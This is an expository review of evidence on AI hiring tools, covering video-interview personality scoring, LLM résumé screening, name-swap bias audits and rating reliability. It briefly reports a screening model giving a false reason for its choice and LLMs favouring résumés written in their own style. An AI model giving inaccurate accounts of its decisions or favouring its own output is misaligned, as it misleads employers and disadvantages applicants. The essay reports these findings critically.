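In the right-hand column, the AI's conscientiousness score correlates exactly as strongly with observers' ratings of extraversion as with their ratings of conscientiousness. The AI's scores for the two traits also correlate .85, although observers' ratings of them are nearly unrelated. The most likely explanation is that the system has measured one quality twice, such as how fluent or likeable people seem, and that this quality also slightly raises observers' ratings of both traits. A vendor could make both systems look respectable by publishing only the top two rows.

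Researchers often summarize a large table with a few averages. Convergence is the average correlation between the two methods for the same trait, here .55 for the system that passes and .50 for the other. Subtracting the average correlation between the methods for different traits (.10 and .45) from convergence leaves .45 and .05. Subtracting the correlation between the AI's own two scores (.25 and .85) from convergence leaves .30 and −.35. Both differences should be clearly positive.

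The table works best when the two methods make different errors. If the observers and the AI both mistake long words for a sign of conscientiousness, their scores will agree because of that shared error, and the agreement will look like convergence.

### Learning from applicants or from observers

Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of check in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, using mock interviews with 1,073 people in three samples. In the first, 324 online workers talked fairly freely about a personal topic or their dream job. In the second, 432 students answered questions about themselves, leadership and teamwork. In the third, 317 students answered five questions, each written to bring out one of the Big Five traits. Most participants filled in a personality questionnaire, and student raters with an hour or two of training watched the videos and rated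 the same traits.

The researchers turned each interview into counts of words and phrases, and measures of voice and facial movement. They then built thirty regression models, one for each combination of trait, sample and standard of truth. They trained half the models to predict people's own questionnaire answers and half to predict the raters' judgements.

When tested on new people from the same sample, the models of raters' judgements had an average convergence of .40, and the models of self-reports had .12. Each model was also given a harder test on the other samples, where people had answered different questions. Convergence was then .37 for the models of raters' judgements and .07 for the models of self-reports. A correlation of .07 is close to useless, so the researchers didn't check whether the self-report models could distinguish between traits.

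Small training samples may explain part of the failure. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites InterviewBERT, which other researchers developed with more than 3 million job-interview transcripts. It reached an average correlation of .37 with HEXACO traits. Hickman and colleagues suggest that more data would help models of self-reports in particular.

The models of raters' judgements also distinguished between traits, but only weakly. In new samples, convergence exceeded the average correlation between different traits across methods by .17. It exceeded the average correlation among the AI's own scores for different traits by only .07, and for the models from the third sample that difference was slightly negative. Human interviewers are a weak standard of comparison here, since they also tend not to distinguish clearly between traits.

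A fourth sample of 99 students took the same interview twice, typically 11 days apart. The table gives three results for each trait. The first two are for the models of raters' judgements, and the third is the average agreement between people's questionnaires and the raters in the three main samples.

| Trait | Same model, two interviews | Models from different samples, two interviews | Self-report and raters |
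|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .70 | .66 | .33 |
| Conscientiousness | .65 | .53 | .09 |
| Openness | .52 | .31 | .15 |
| Agreeableness | .43 | .19 | .30 |
| Emotional stability | .23 | .05 | .20 |

The second column of figures compares models that have the same label and the same kinds of input but different training interviews. Two extraversion models largely agree about who is extraverted, while two emotional stability models show almost no agreement. An employer would get different applicants depending on which of those two it used. SIOP's summary of the study for practitioners repeats the advice to assess visible traits and gives agreeableness and extraversion as examples. The results support that advice for extraversion, but the agreeableness scores were among the least consistent.

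### What the conscientiousness score picks up

All three conscientiousness models scored people higher for saying more and for using words of more than six letters, and lower for using words such as "OK" and "yes". All three extraversion models also scored people higher for saying more, as well as for loudness, fast speech and variation in smiling. Hickman and colleagues consider these cues relevant to the traits. That seems right for loudness and extraversion, but long words seem to be at least as much a sign of vocabulary as of persistence.

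The students' academic records allow a rough test of this, because conscientious students tend to get better grades, while conscientiousness has little to do with verbal test scores. Self-reported conscientiousness fit that pattern. In the two student samples, it correlated .22 and .25 with high-school grades, and −.01 and .06 with scores on the verbal part of the SAT, a college admissions test. The AI's conscientiousness scores did not fit it. Averaged over the four comparisons in new samples, they correlated .13 with high-school grades, .04 with college grades and .15 with the verbal SAT.

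These correlations are small and come from a few hundred students, and the researchers read the academic results as modest support for their scores. But the pattern is what one would expect if the score contained some verbal ability. The raters' judgements of conscientiousness, which the models learned from, show the same pattern. They correlated .17 and .19 with the verbal SAT but only .09 and .10 with high-school grades.

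In *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) trained models to score general mental ability, verbal ability and "intellect", meaning how clever a person seems to strangers. Neither tone of voice nor facial behaviour improved on what people said as a predictor, so the researchers recommend using words alone. Scores from the intellect models were more strongly related to outcomes than the observer ratings used to train them, possibly because a model smooths out individual raters' quirks. However, there was limited evidence that these scores measured intellect specifically, and models trained on the three different labels captured much the same behaviour. The researchers also tested for bias in both measurement and prediction, which goes further than the usual comparison of group averages.

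### Who knows what a person is like?

The gap between .37 and .07 comes from the difference between predicting raters' judgements and predicting questionnaire scores. Raters' judgements are easier to predict because the raters watched the same recording that the model analyses. A questionnaire covers years of thoughts, habits and moods, most of which never come up in seven minutes of video.

Personality psychologists treat self-reports as descriptions of a person's identity and observers' reports as descriptions of their reputation. People know more than observers do about their own worries and private thoughts, which favours self-reports for emotional stability. Observers can see things that people miss about themselves, such as their facial expressions, and have less reason to flatter. That favours observers for traits on which everyone wants to look good, such as conscientiousness when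 a job is at stake.

How much the sources disagree also depends on the interview, and well-aimed questions clearly improve agreement on some traits. In the 2021 study, agreement between self-reports and raters on conscientiousness was only .09. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AVI-Personality*, found agreement of .41 on the same trait among 646 people who applied on video for a fictitious management traineeship. They asked applicants directly about times when their work or workspace was disorganized, and their raters had nine hours of training. Agreement was .42 for extraversion but only .25 for agreeableness and .22 for honesty-humility.

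Zhang and colleagues prefer observers' ratings as the standard for AI, partly because those ratings explained 18–27% of the variation in recruiters' judgements of the applicants, while self-reports explained 3–11%. This support is weak because the recruiters had watched the same videos as the observers, so an applicant who told a good story could impress both groups. The recruiters' ratings of integrity, collegiality, social versatility and development orientation also reflected a single underlying dimension, much like the fluency system in the invented table. A model trained on such ratings will probably produce four scores that all measure that dimension.

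Colleagues and friends would be better judges than strangers watching a video, because they have seen whether the person meets deadlines. None of the interview studies described here used acquaintances' ratings as the standard. Scores could also be checked against behaviour, such as arriving on time or finishing tasks, which is harder to fake. But a single record of behaviour is a narrow sample of a broad trait, and it also depends on circumstances. For example, a careful worker may arrive late because they have to take their children to two different schools.

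No source is good enough to be treated as the truth by itself, so it makes sense to compare a new score with several and name it after what it matched. A more accurate label for the output of the models that learned from raters would be "how conscientious this person seems to a trained stranger after a short interview". That score might be useful for jobs that involve making that kind of impression on customers, but it is much less obviously relevant for a night-shift stock controller.

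### Models with no training on the interviews

An employer can use a general product instead of collecting ratings. In *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019) tested IBM's Watson Personality Insights, a commercial service that inferred traits from text, on mock interviews. Its agreeableness scores had a low correlation with both self-ratings and observers' ratings, and its openness scores had a low correlation with self-ratings. The extraversion and conscientiousness scores showed no evidence of validity, and the correlations for neuroticism ran in the opposite direction from what theory predicts. The language model behind the scores came from Twitter posts, and people speak differently in interviews than they write on Twitter.

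General-purpose language models did better at first with extraversion than with conscientiousness. Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, transcripts of mock interviews with 685 people. Four questions concerned each of the two traits. The researchers compared the ratings with those of trained observers using

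R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average rating)

which is 1 for a perfect match and below 0 when the model does worse than giving everyone the average rating. GPT-4 scored .53 for extraversion and .11 for conscientiousness. A much smaller model that had trained on the same interviews scored .36 and .23. Against self-reports, GPT-4 scored .18 for extraversion and below 0 for conscientiousness.

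Both language models also had negative R² values against recruiters' ratings of competencies and overall suitability. A model that ranked everyone correctly but rated them too generously could also have a negative R², so these results do not prove that the rankings were worthless. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models were unsuitable for selecting candidates. They also examined the effects of gender, age, attractiveness and education, and found that AI ratings could reproduce human observers' biases and sometimes increase them.

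Results with later models conflict. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave GPT-4.1 Mini and versions of Meta's Llama and DeepSeek transcripts of research interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The ratings were highly consistent across repeated runs, but their highest correlation with self-reports was .27, for the questionnaire item "tends to be lazy". Conscientiousness was the only one of the five traits on which any model's correlation passed .15. These results suggest that the models consistently linked certain ways of speaking to conscientiousness, but that those links had little to do with how people described themselves.

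Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, report much better results. They asked seven commercial language models to score people's personalities from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as other people's descriptions usually do, or better, and the average of the models' scores agreed best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, they predicted stress, social behaviour and whether a person had received a psychiatric diagnosis.

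Several differences could account for the conflict. Zhu and colleagues used a questionnaire with only two items per trait, which adds noise, and they scored each model separately. A diary or a stream of thought may also reveal more than an account of a stressful event. More text does not guarantee closer agreement, though. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had two years of Facebook posts, but their scores correlated only .18 to .31 with self-reports, even after correction for error in the questionnaire. Some recent comparisons favour untrained models, but in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, agreement with self-reports rose as researchers customized the models more, and models without any customization did worst.

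Wright and colleagues have the most encouraging evidence, and newer models may do better still. But unlike job applicants, their participants had nothing to gain by seeming conscientious, so the good results may not hold in hiring.

### Prediction beyond a questionnaire

An interview score could justify its cost by predicting something at work that a questionnaire misses. Sylvara, Wang and colleagues tested this in the working paper *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, in which 130 students and 88 working adults typed answers to a chatbot's questions about how they had behaved in past work situations. The researchers scored the answers twice, once with a model trained partly on 203 earlier interviews conducted by people and once with a language model given only instructions.

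The machine scores agreed moderately with human ratings of the same answers, but there was limited evidence that they distinguished one trait from another. They still improved the prediction of organizational citizenship behaviour (helping colleagues and doing other useful things outside one's duties) beyond what self-reported personality predicted. People wrote far less to the chatbot than others had said to human interviewers, which left less evidence to score.

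Of these personality studies, this one comes closest to a test against work outcomes, but its outcome measure is weak. Participants reported their own citizenship behaviour in a survey during the same study. People who like to present themselves as helpful could write warm stories for the chatbot and also rate themselves generously in the survey, and the two would correlate however those people behave at work. Supervisors had rated the people in the earlier interviews, but the researchers used that sample only for training. Repeating the test with ratings from supervisors or colleagues would improve it.

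### Scores that change with the file

Convergence studies need participants' cooperation and often the vendor's. An outsider with a subscription can run an easier test by changing something unrelated to personality and seeing whether the score changes. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) bought access to Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial tools that inferred personality from résumés and social media profiles and could rank job candidates by it. Both tools reported scores on DiSC, a four-trait scheme of dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. The DiSC website advises against using the scheme to screen applicants.

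The auditors recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University and submitted different versions of their materials between November 2020 and September 2021. They considered a rank correlation of .90 between versions the minimum for decisions about individuals, and .95 desirable.

| Change | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the same résumé | .82 to .92 | .98 to 1.00 |
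| Résumé replaced by LinkedIn profile | .23 to .53 | As low as .09 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | .08 to .69 |
| Same résumé, scored again after a month | Identical | .96 to 1.00 |

File format affected some people's Crystal scores more than the correlations suggest. The steadiness scores fell into separate clusters. For two people, the score jumped from about 30 with plain text to about 60 with a PDF, and the reverse happened for two others.

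The difference between résumés and LinkedIn profiles matters more in practice, because both tools let a recruiter rank candidates from the two sources together. Humantic AI's scores were roughly bell-shaped, so the arcsine formula can be used to estimate how often rankings would change. At a correlation of .09, two candidates would keep the same order only about 53% of the time when the recruiter switched from résumés to profiles. Rhea and colleagues scored the résumés and profiles four months apart with Humantic AI, but the tool's scores agreed almost perfectly after one month, so the delay probably doesn't explain so large a change. With Crystal, they scored both on the same day.

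A vendor could fairly argue that a person's résumé and profile should produce slightly different scores because they contain different information, but then it can't treat the scores as interchangeable. A change in scores caused by adding a link to the résumé is harder to defend. Humantic AI appeared to pull in the LinkedIn profile whenever it found a link, and it stored the profile's connection to any email address in the document. In one case it attached a student's profile to the email address of the student's referee.

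The audit used a small, narrow sample and did not test the tools' overall "job fit" scores, and the products may have changed since 2021. It tested only whether scores were stable, so passing would have proved little. Failing is still informative, because no theory of conscientiousness makes the trait depend on whether a document was saved as a PDF.

### When a wrong label does no harm

A vendor could admit that its conscientiousness score partly measures fluency and still defend the score by saying that it predicts performance. This defence has a respectable precedent, since Cronbach and Meehl describe an employer who uses a block test only for what it predicts. HireVue can defend its scores in the same way, whether or not its "composure" score measures composure.

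The defence is acceptable if the employer has criterion-related evidence for that score, for that kind of job and applicant, and uses the score only to predict that criterion. The employer should also have some idea of what the score measures and why it would matter for the work. Fluency is part of the job when handling billing calls, but in a warehouse, a correlation between fluency and supervisors' ratings might mean only that supervisors like good talkers. An unknown component of the score could also predict differently for different groups, so the employer should check for differential prediction.

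It stops being acceptable when the label does the work of missing evidence. A vendor might say that research has shown conscientiousness to predict performance, that its score measures conscientiousness, and that the score therefore predicts performance. The argument fails even if both premises are roughly true. Sackett and colleagues put the validity of conscientiousness questionnaires at .21. Suppose an AI score correlates .50 with such a questionnaire, which is better than most of the results above. If the score relates to performance only through what the questionnaire measures, its expected validity is .50 × .21, or about .1, and the higher scorer of two applicants would be the better performer about 53% of the time. Without that assumption, the two correlations hardly constrain the answer. The possible range is

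.50 × .21 ± √((1 − .50²) × (1 − .21²))

or from −.74 to .95. Only a study that correlates the AI score itself with performance can narrow it.

The label also matters when people act on its meaning. A manager who reads that a new employee is low in conscientiousness may supervise that person more closely. An applicant who gets the score as feedback may believe it. An employer that adds a "conscientiousness" score to an interview rating, expecting two kinds of information, may be counting fluency twice. In each case a good correlation with performance isn't enough to justify the label, because people rely on the description as well as the prediction.

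A developer could drop the personality label and train a model directly on job performance. Hickman and colleagues think this might make interviews harder to fake, but they warn that the model would inherit any bias in supervisors' ratings. An employer would also have little basis for using the score in a different job, because the employer could not say which quality both jobs require.

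## Language models that screen résumés

An employer with thousands of applications can give each résumé, along with the job advertisement, to a general-purpose language model and ask whom to interview. HireVue's scoring models learned from trained raters, but an off-the-shelf language model has learned nothing specific about the employer's jobs and comes without a validation study. Performance records take months to build up and cover only the people hired, so most researchers have compared the model's choices with something other than job performance.

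Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* by generating the résumés themselves, so they knew in advance which of two was better.

### Résumés with a known answer

The researchers collected 186 advertisements for 25 job titles, mostly in technology and sales, from the recruitment platform Greenhouse. A language model sorted the qualifications in each advertisement into required and preferred. It then wrote a base résumé that met all the requirements and none of the preferences. It made better résumés by adding k of the preferred qualifications and worse ones by removing k of the required qualifications, with k set to 1, 2 or 3.

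Suppose the electricity company's advertisement for billing agents requires a year of customer service, experience with billing software and fluent English, and prefers applicants who speak Spanish. The base résumé meets the three requirements. With k = 1, the better version adds Spanish, and a worse version might drop the experience with billing software.

For other pairs, a language model reworded a base résumé without changing the qualifications, and the researchers gave the two versions different demographic signals. Some signals were names common among Black or White men or women. Others were explicit, such as an award from a professional association for one of these groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each generated a set of résumés, in case a model favoured its own writing. There were 6,809 pairs in all.

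Two rules supply the right answers. If A has every relevant qualification that B has and at least one more, the screener should choose A. If both have the same relevant qualifications, it should treat them as equal. Each model saw the two résumés in random order and could choose one or abstain. Castleman and colleagues then calculated two figures:

"criterion validity" = share of unequal pairs in which the model chose the better résumé

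"discriminant validity" = share of equal pairs in which the model abstained

In the table, the paired figures are for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

| Model | Better résumé chosen, k = 1 | Better résumé chosen, k = 3 | Abstained on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .87, .93 | .99, .99 | .95 |
| GPT-5 | .83, .90 | .98, .99 | .98 |
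| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .82, .88 | .98, .98 | .99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | .74, .82 | .96, .99 | .37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .73, .84 | .95, .99 | .75 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | .66, .73 | .91, .95 | .90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .64, .67 | .73, .81 | .18 |
| GPT-4o mini | .50, .59 | .86, .97 | .72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .44, .50 | .76, .88 | .96 |

The best models almost always identified the better résumé when three qualifications were changed, but they missed it in 7% to 18% of pairs when only one was changed. Small differences matter most in practice because many applicants in a large pool are nearly alike on paper.

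The two figures need to be read together, because a model that always abstained would score perfectly on the equal pairs and zero on the unequal ones. On software engineering pairs, averaged over the three values of k, the two Llama models chose the better résumé about equally often (74% of pairs for the small model and 72% for the large one). But the small model chose the worse résumé in 14% of pairs and abstained in 12%, while the large one chose the worse résumé in 2% and abstained in 26%. The large model would be much safer for an employer that passes undecided cases to a recruiter, but not for one that treats "no preference" as a rejection.

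Across all the jobs, most models abstained on fewer than 90% of equal pairs, and some small models did no better than guessing. The models' explanations were sometimes false. One model preferred a résumé for its "better formatting" when both résumés had similar formatting.

Rewording the instructions made little difference to most models but a large difference to a few. When a person rephrased the prompt for software engineering jobs, the rate at which Gemma 3 12B chose the better résumé fell from .96 to .69, and its rate of abstaining on equal pairs rose from .37 to .89. The new wording mostly made the model more likely to abstain. Two employers who word their prompts differently could therefore get quite different shortlists from the same model.

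The researchers also tried real résumés that software engineers and financial analysts had posted on Reddit. They added any missing requirements and then made better and worse versions as before. For software engineers, the average share of better résumés chosen fell from about .87 to .78. Claude Sonnet 4's share fell from .97 to .92 and GPT-5's from .94 to .87. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten real résumés per job, but Castleman and colleagues are right to call their main results optimistic.

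### A later rerun

Newer models have since replaced all nine. The closest thing to a rerun is *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), which built 210 résumés in the same way for 14 Indian job advertisements, including jobs in law, medicine and teaching. It tested four open-weight models, most of them newer: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. It did not test the leading commercial models, which may well do better.

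Scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications more reliably than decisions to shortlist or reject did. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the base résumé an average score of 72. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2, but the model shortlisted every version every time. When Roy and colleagues asked the models about each qualification separately, MiniMax-M3 detected 26% of the missing requirements and DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%.

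When the models compared two résumés side by side, the order also affected their choices. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger résumé 58% more often when it came second than when it came first, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it 45% more often. Both picked it less than half the time when it came first. The random order in the earlier study keeps this bias from favouring either answer, but it also hides the bias in the average. For an applicant, the result is unreliable because it depends on the order in which the software loads the files.

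### What kind of evidence this is

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged .96 on what the study calls criterion validity, which is the share of constructed pairs in which the model gave the answer that the researchers had built in. The .42 for structured interviews is also called criterion validity, but it is a correlation with job performance, so the two figures are not comparable. If a vendor printed them side by side, an employer might wrongly conclude that the model is more than twice as good. The study did not measure anyone's job performance, so it contains no criterion-related evidence under the Standards.

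The study also uses "discriminant validity" in an unusual sense, since it has no measures of different traits to compare. It checks whether a model abstains when two candidates are equally qualified. This is closer to a check for Messick's construct-irrelevant variance, because it tests whether a name or an award affects the result.

Castleman and colleagues describe their method better when they compare it to metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they can't say what a program's output should be but know how it should change when the input changes. The study checks whether the model's choices change with the stated qualifications and stay the same when only demographic signals change.

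If a billing job requires knowledge of particular software, and deleting that software from a résumé doesn't lower the applicant's chances, the ranking isn't measuring that skill. A screener that often fails this test is unfit for screening applicants, and an employer can run the test in an afternoon, without waiting for performance data. The researchers consider good results on their measures necessary but not sufficient for validity in real hiring.

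One reason they aren't sufficient is that a real applicant seldom has all of another's qualifications and more. Suppose an advertisement lists ten qualifications and each applicant has each of them with probability 1/2, independently. For any single qualification, the chance that B has it and A lacks it is 1/4, so the chance that A has everything B has is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 5.6%. Counting both directions and leaving out ties, only about 11% of pairs contain an applicant who is better by the study's rule. In nearly all the other pairs, each applicant has a qualification the other lacks. For example, A might know the billing software and B might speak Spanish, and the test doesn't measure how well the screener chooses between them.

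Résumés also state skills without demonstrating them. Anyone can add a line about billing software, and a screener that responds perfectly to stated qualifications will credit that line whether or not it is true.

Some of the constructed answers are also debatable, so a model that disagrees with one is not always wrong. In one pair, one résumé listed a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which the study counts as an error. But the advertisement had asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", which the other applicant may have had. In another pair, the better résumé differed by a sentence about the applicant's "technical curiosity and passion". Six of nine models abstained, and a sensible recruiter might have too. When Roy and colleagues showed their own test résumés to 15 experts in the relevant fields, the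 experts agreed with the intended order 81% of the time on average.

### A job advertisement is not a job analysis

These disputes come from using the advertisement to decide what is relevant. Content evidence starts from a job analysis, whereas an advertisement is meant to attract applicants and discourage unsuitable ones. The manager who wrote it may have copied last year's. It may ask for a degree that the work doesn't need and leave out the abusive callers who make agents quit.

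The advertisement also gives no weights beyond "required" and "preferred", and Castleman and colleagues treat all relevant qualifications as equally important. But in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model that Roy and colleagues examined, removing one requirement changed the score by a different amount from removing another. Unequal weights may be reasonable, since three years of experience should probably count for more than familiarity with one program. But without a job analysis, nobody can tell whether the model's weights are right.

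A résumé covers only part of what a job requires, so a better model can't solve the whole problem. For the billing agent, a résumé might give some evidence about finding accounts and recording outcomes, but it shows very little about staying calm under abuse. In Messick's terms, an assessment based only on résumés underrepresents the construct, whichever model reads them.

The method could still help provide content evidence, because it works with any list of qualifications. An employer could replace the advertisement with the results of a job analysis and include pairs in which one applicant has an important skill and the other has two minor ones. Experienced agents could decide which applicant should be chosen. A model that agreed with them would at least be giving weight to the right qualifications, as far as a résumé can show them.

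### Borrowing the answer from recruiters

*Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's ratings of 736 real résumés with human ratings on a five-point scale, treating the human ratings as correct. The correlations were .57 for work experience, .41 for education, .38 for skills and .34 for certifications. The human raters were trained students, but on a sample of 60 résumés their ratings correlated about .9 with those of three industry experts.

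Exact agreement was far lower, with kappa values between .02 and .23. Kappa measures how often two raters give the same rating, beyond chance, so it falls when one rater is consistently stricter, even if both rank the applicants in the same order. Much of the disagreement came from such differences in strictness. When a job required no certifications and the applicant had none, people gave a 3 for meeting the requirement, while GPT-4 gave a 1. Clearer instructions removed many of these differences. Other disagreements were errors by the model, such as reading a requirement for a bachelor's degree as one for a high-school diploma.

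Scoring a model by its agreement with human raters counts the raters' shared mistakes as correct. If every rater overvalues a famous employer, a model that does the same will look more accurate than one that judges better than the raters. Using other language models as judges doesn't help much. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgements on 39% of résumés.

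Past hiring decisions seem a more solid basis for testing a model, because an employer acted on them. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They counted a candidate as successful after an outcome such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing would give an AUC of .50. The language models, all now superseded, scored .74 to .77. A model made by Eightfold, which employed all four researchers, scored .85.

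These figures measure how well a model predicts recruiters' decisions. Eightfold's model was trained on earlier hiring data, so it could learn recruiters' preferences whether or not those preferences lead to good hires. The comparison therefore favours it over language models that were not trained on such data. Recruiters may also have seen Eightfold's scores when they chose whom to interview. If so, the scores helped produce the decisions they appear to predict, a problem psychologists call criterion contamination.

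Sood's *RecruitBench*, a Stanford student project from 2026, used a similar outcome for candidates who were harder to judge. Professional recruiters had already selected all 1,594 for 18 start-up jobs, and 31% went on to an interview. GPT-5.2 had an AUC of .62 when it saw only the résumé and the job description. This rose to .685 when it also saw résumés of similar candidates who had been accepted and a profile of the hiring manager, based on a conversation about what the manager wanted. With 470 candidates in the test set, the 95% confidence interval for .685 is roughly .63 to .74.

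GPT-5.2 is newer than any of the models in the Eightfold study, yet its AUC was lower. The most likely explanation is range restriction, since the recruiters had already removed the obviously unsuitable candidates. An AUC from one applicant pool is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on another. Adding the manager's profile made it easier to predict whom the manager would interview, but the manager may value the wrong things. Sood does not assume that the interview decisions were optimal or unbiased.

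A program that only checked for the listed qualifications, if it could recognize them in any wording, would get every pair of constructed résumés right, but on the real candidates in *RecruitBench*, the best keyword method had an AUC of only .545, barely better than guessing. The comparison is a little unfair because recruiters had probably already checked these candidates' basic qualifications, but a long shortlist often looks much like this pool.

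Reaching an interview also depends on things other than merit. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) points out that such records mix exposure, preference and qualification. A strong candidate may fail to advance because nobody opened the application, the position had just been filled, or the candidate had taken another job. None of these studies followed candidates after they were hired, though some field experiments with AI interviewers have.

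### Changing only the name

Audits for bias usually don't require the auditor to judge which applicant is better. The auditor changes the name on a résumé to suggest a different race or sex and compares the decisions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, using 24,024 pairs of profiles for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

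The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations of models and think that changes in training after 2023 explain it. That is plausible, but they include only one model from the older generation. Castleman and colleagues provide some support. When they forced models to choose between equally qualified applicants, the models tended to choose White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. They also report the opposite for race in software engineering when models could abstain, but the race figures behind that result match their figures for men and women in every cell, so this may be a copying error.

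Average gaps can hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, advanced only one of the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, even though they had the same qualifications and differed only in name. About 2,180 of these decisions favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Swapping one White name for another would show how much of this is related to race and how much would happen with any change of name. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of caste-associated surnames, but in one case GPT-OSS-120B scored the same résumé 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy".

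The direction of a bias can also depend on the question. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were more likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a preregistered audit covering hiring, lending and medical triage, concludes that the choice of audit method can matter as much as the demographic differences under study. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), changing the name on a résumé left the facts in the model's summary stable, but its evaluative wording varied at the extremes, which an audit of averages could easily miss. An audit therefore needs to use the employer's model, question and output format.

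Finding no bias in name-swap tests would still leave other group differences untested. Eightfold's software had removed the names before the language models saw the résumés, yet each model's selection rate for the lowest-scoring racial group was 64% to 81% of its rate for the highest-scoring group. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute this to bias in the models. The figures show adverse impact, which New York City's required bias audits also check for, but not its cause. The groups may have applied for different jobs or had different experience, or the models may have responded to cues such as the name of a college. Swapping names can't distinguish between these explanations or test for differential prediction.

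### When AI writes the résumé

Applicants also use language models, which creates another irrelevant influence on the score. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models rewrite the short summary at the top of 2,245 résumés, using the rest of each résumé. People had written these résumés before such tools were common. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and chose the one it judged stronger.

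After controlling for measurable features of the writing, the researchers estimated the bias of the major models at 67% to 82%. Bias here is the chance that a model picks its own summary over an equally good human one, minus the chance that it picks the human one. A model with a bias of 82% picks its own summary about 91% of the time, and one with a bias of 67% does so about 84% of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

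These figures probably overstate the effect in real screening. The models saw only the two summaries, usually a few dozen words each, with no job description or work history, so style was bound to count for a lot. The models, from the GPT-4o era, are also out of date. Simple remedies (telling a model to ignore who wrote the text, or letting several models vote) reduced the preference for its own writing over human writing by 17% to 63%.

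Castleman and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini did not necessarily do better on résumés they had written. This is only weak evidence that the models don't favor their own writing, because the same model wrote both résumés in each pair, so any bias toward its own style would have cancelled out.

Combining the two designs would be more useful. A model could be given the job description and two full résumés, one from an applicant with an AI-written summary and one from an applicant who wrote their own but has one more of the required qualifications. If the model often chose the first applicant, the employer would know that the choice of writing tool was outweighing a skill the job requires.

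## Language models that rate interviews and work

A model that scores an interview answer or a finished report needs a scale, unlike one that only picks the better of two résumés. The employer will compare its score with a cut-off or with the scores of people it rated on other days. Psychologists know a good deal about how such ratings go wrong when interviewers and supervisors give them, and their checks also apply to language models. They check whether a rater would give the same rating again, whether other raters agree, and whether the rater uses the whole scale or puts nearly everyone slightly above the middle.

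### What can change a score

Suppose a model gives an applicant for the billing job 3 out of 5 for an answer about an abusive caller. The score might be 4 on another run of the same model, with sample answers in the prompt, with a newer version of the model, or with a question that suited the applicant better. If the model rates several applicants at once, the score may also depend on who else is in the batch and their order. A vendor that only reran one prompt on one model has measured how much scores change between runs, but not how much they change with the prompt, version, question or batch.

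Researchers usually summarize agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. For single ratings, a common version is

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The raters may be people, different models or repeated runs of one model. Variance between raters is large when some are stricter than others. The remaining variance covers everything else, such as one rater favoring a particular applicant. An intraclass correlation (ICC) of .80 means that 80% of the variation in single ratings comes from differences between the applicants. A low ICC can mean that the raters disagree or that the applicants hardly differ.

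Language models can repeat their own ratings closely. *Is GPT-4 a reliable rater?* (Hackl, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reported intraclass correlations (ICCs) of .94 to .99 for GPT-4's ratings of text under a clear prompt. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), two language models rated simulated counselling sessions three times each, with ICCs of .85 and .94. The ICC for single human experts was .20.

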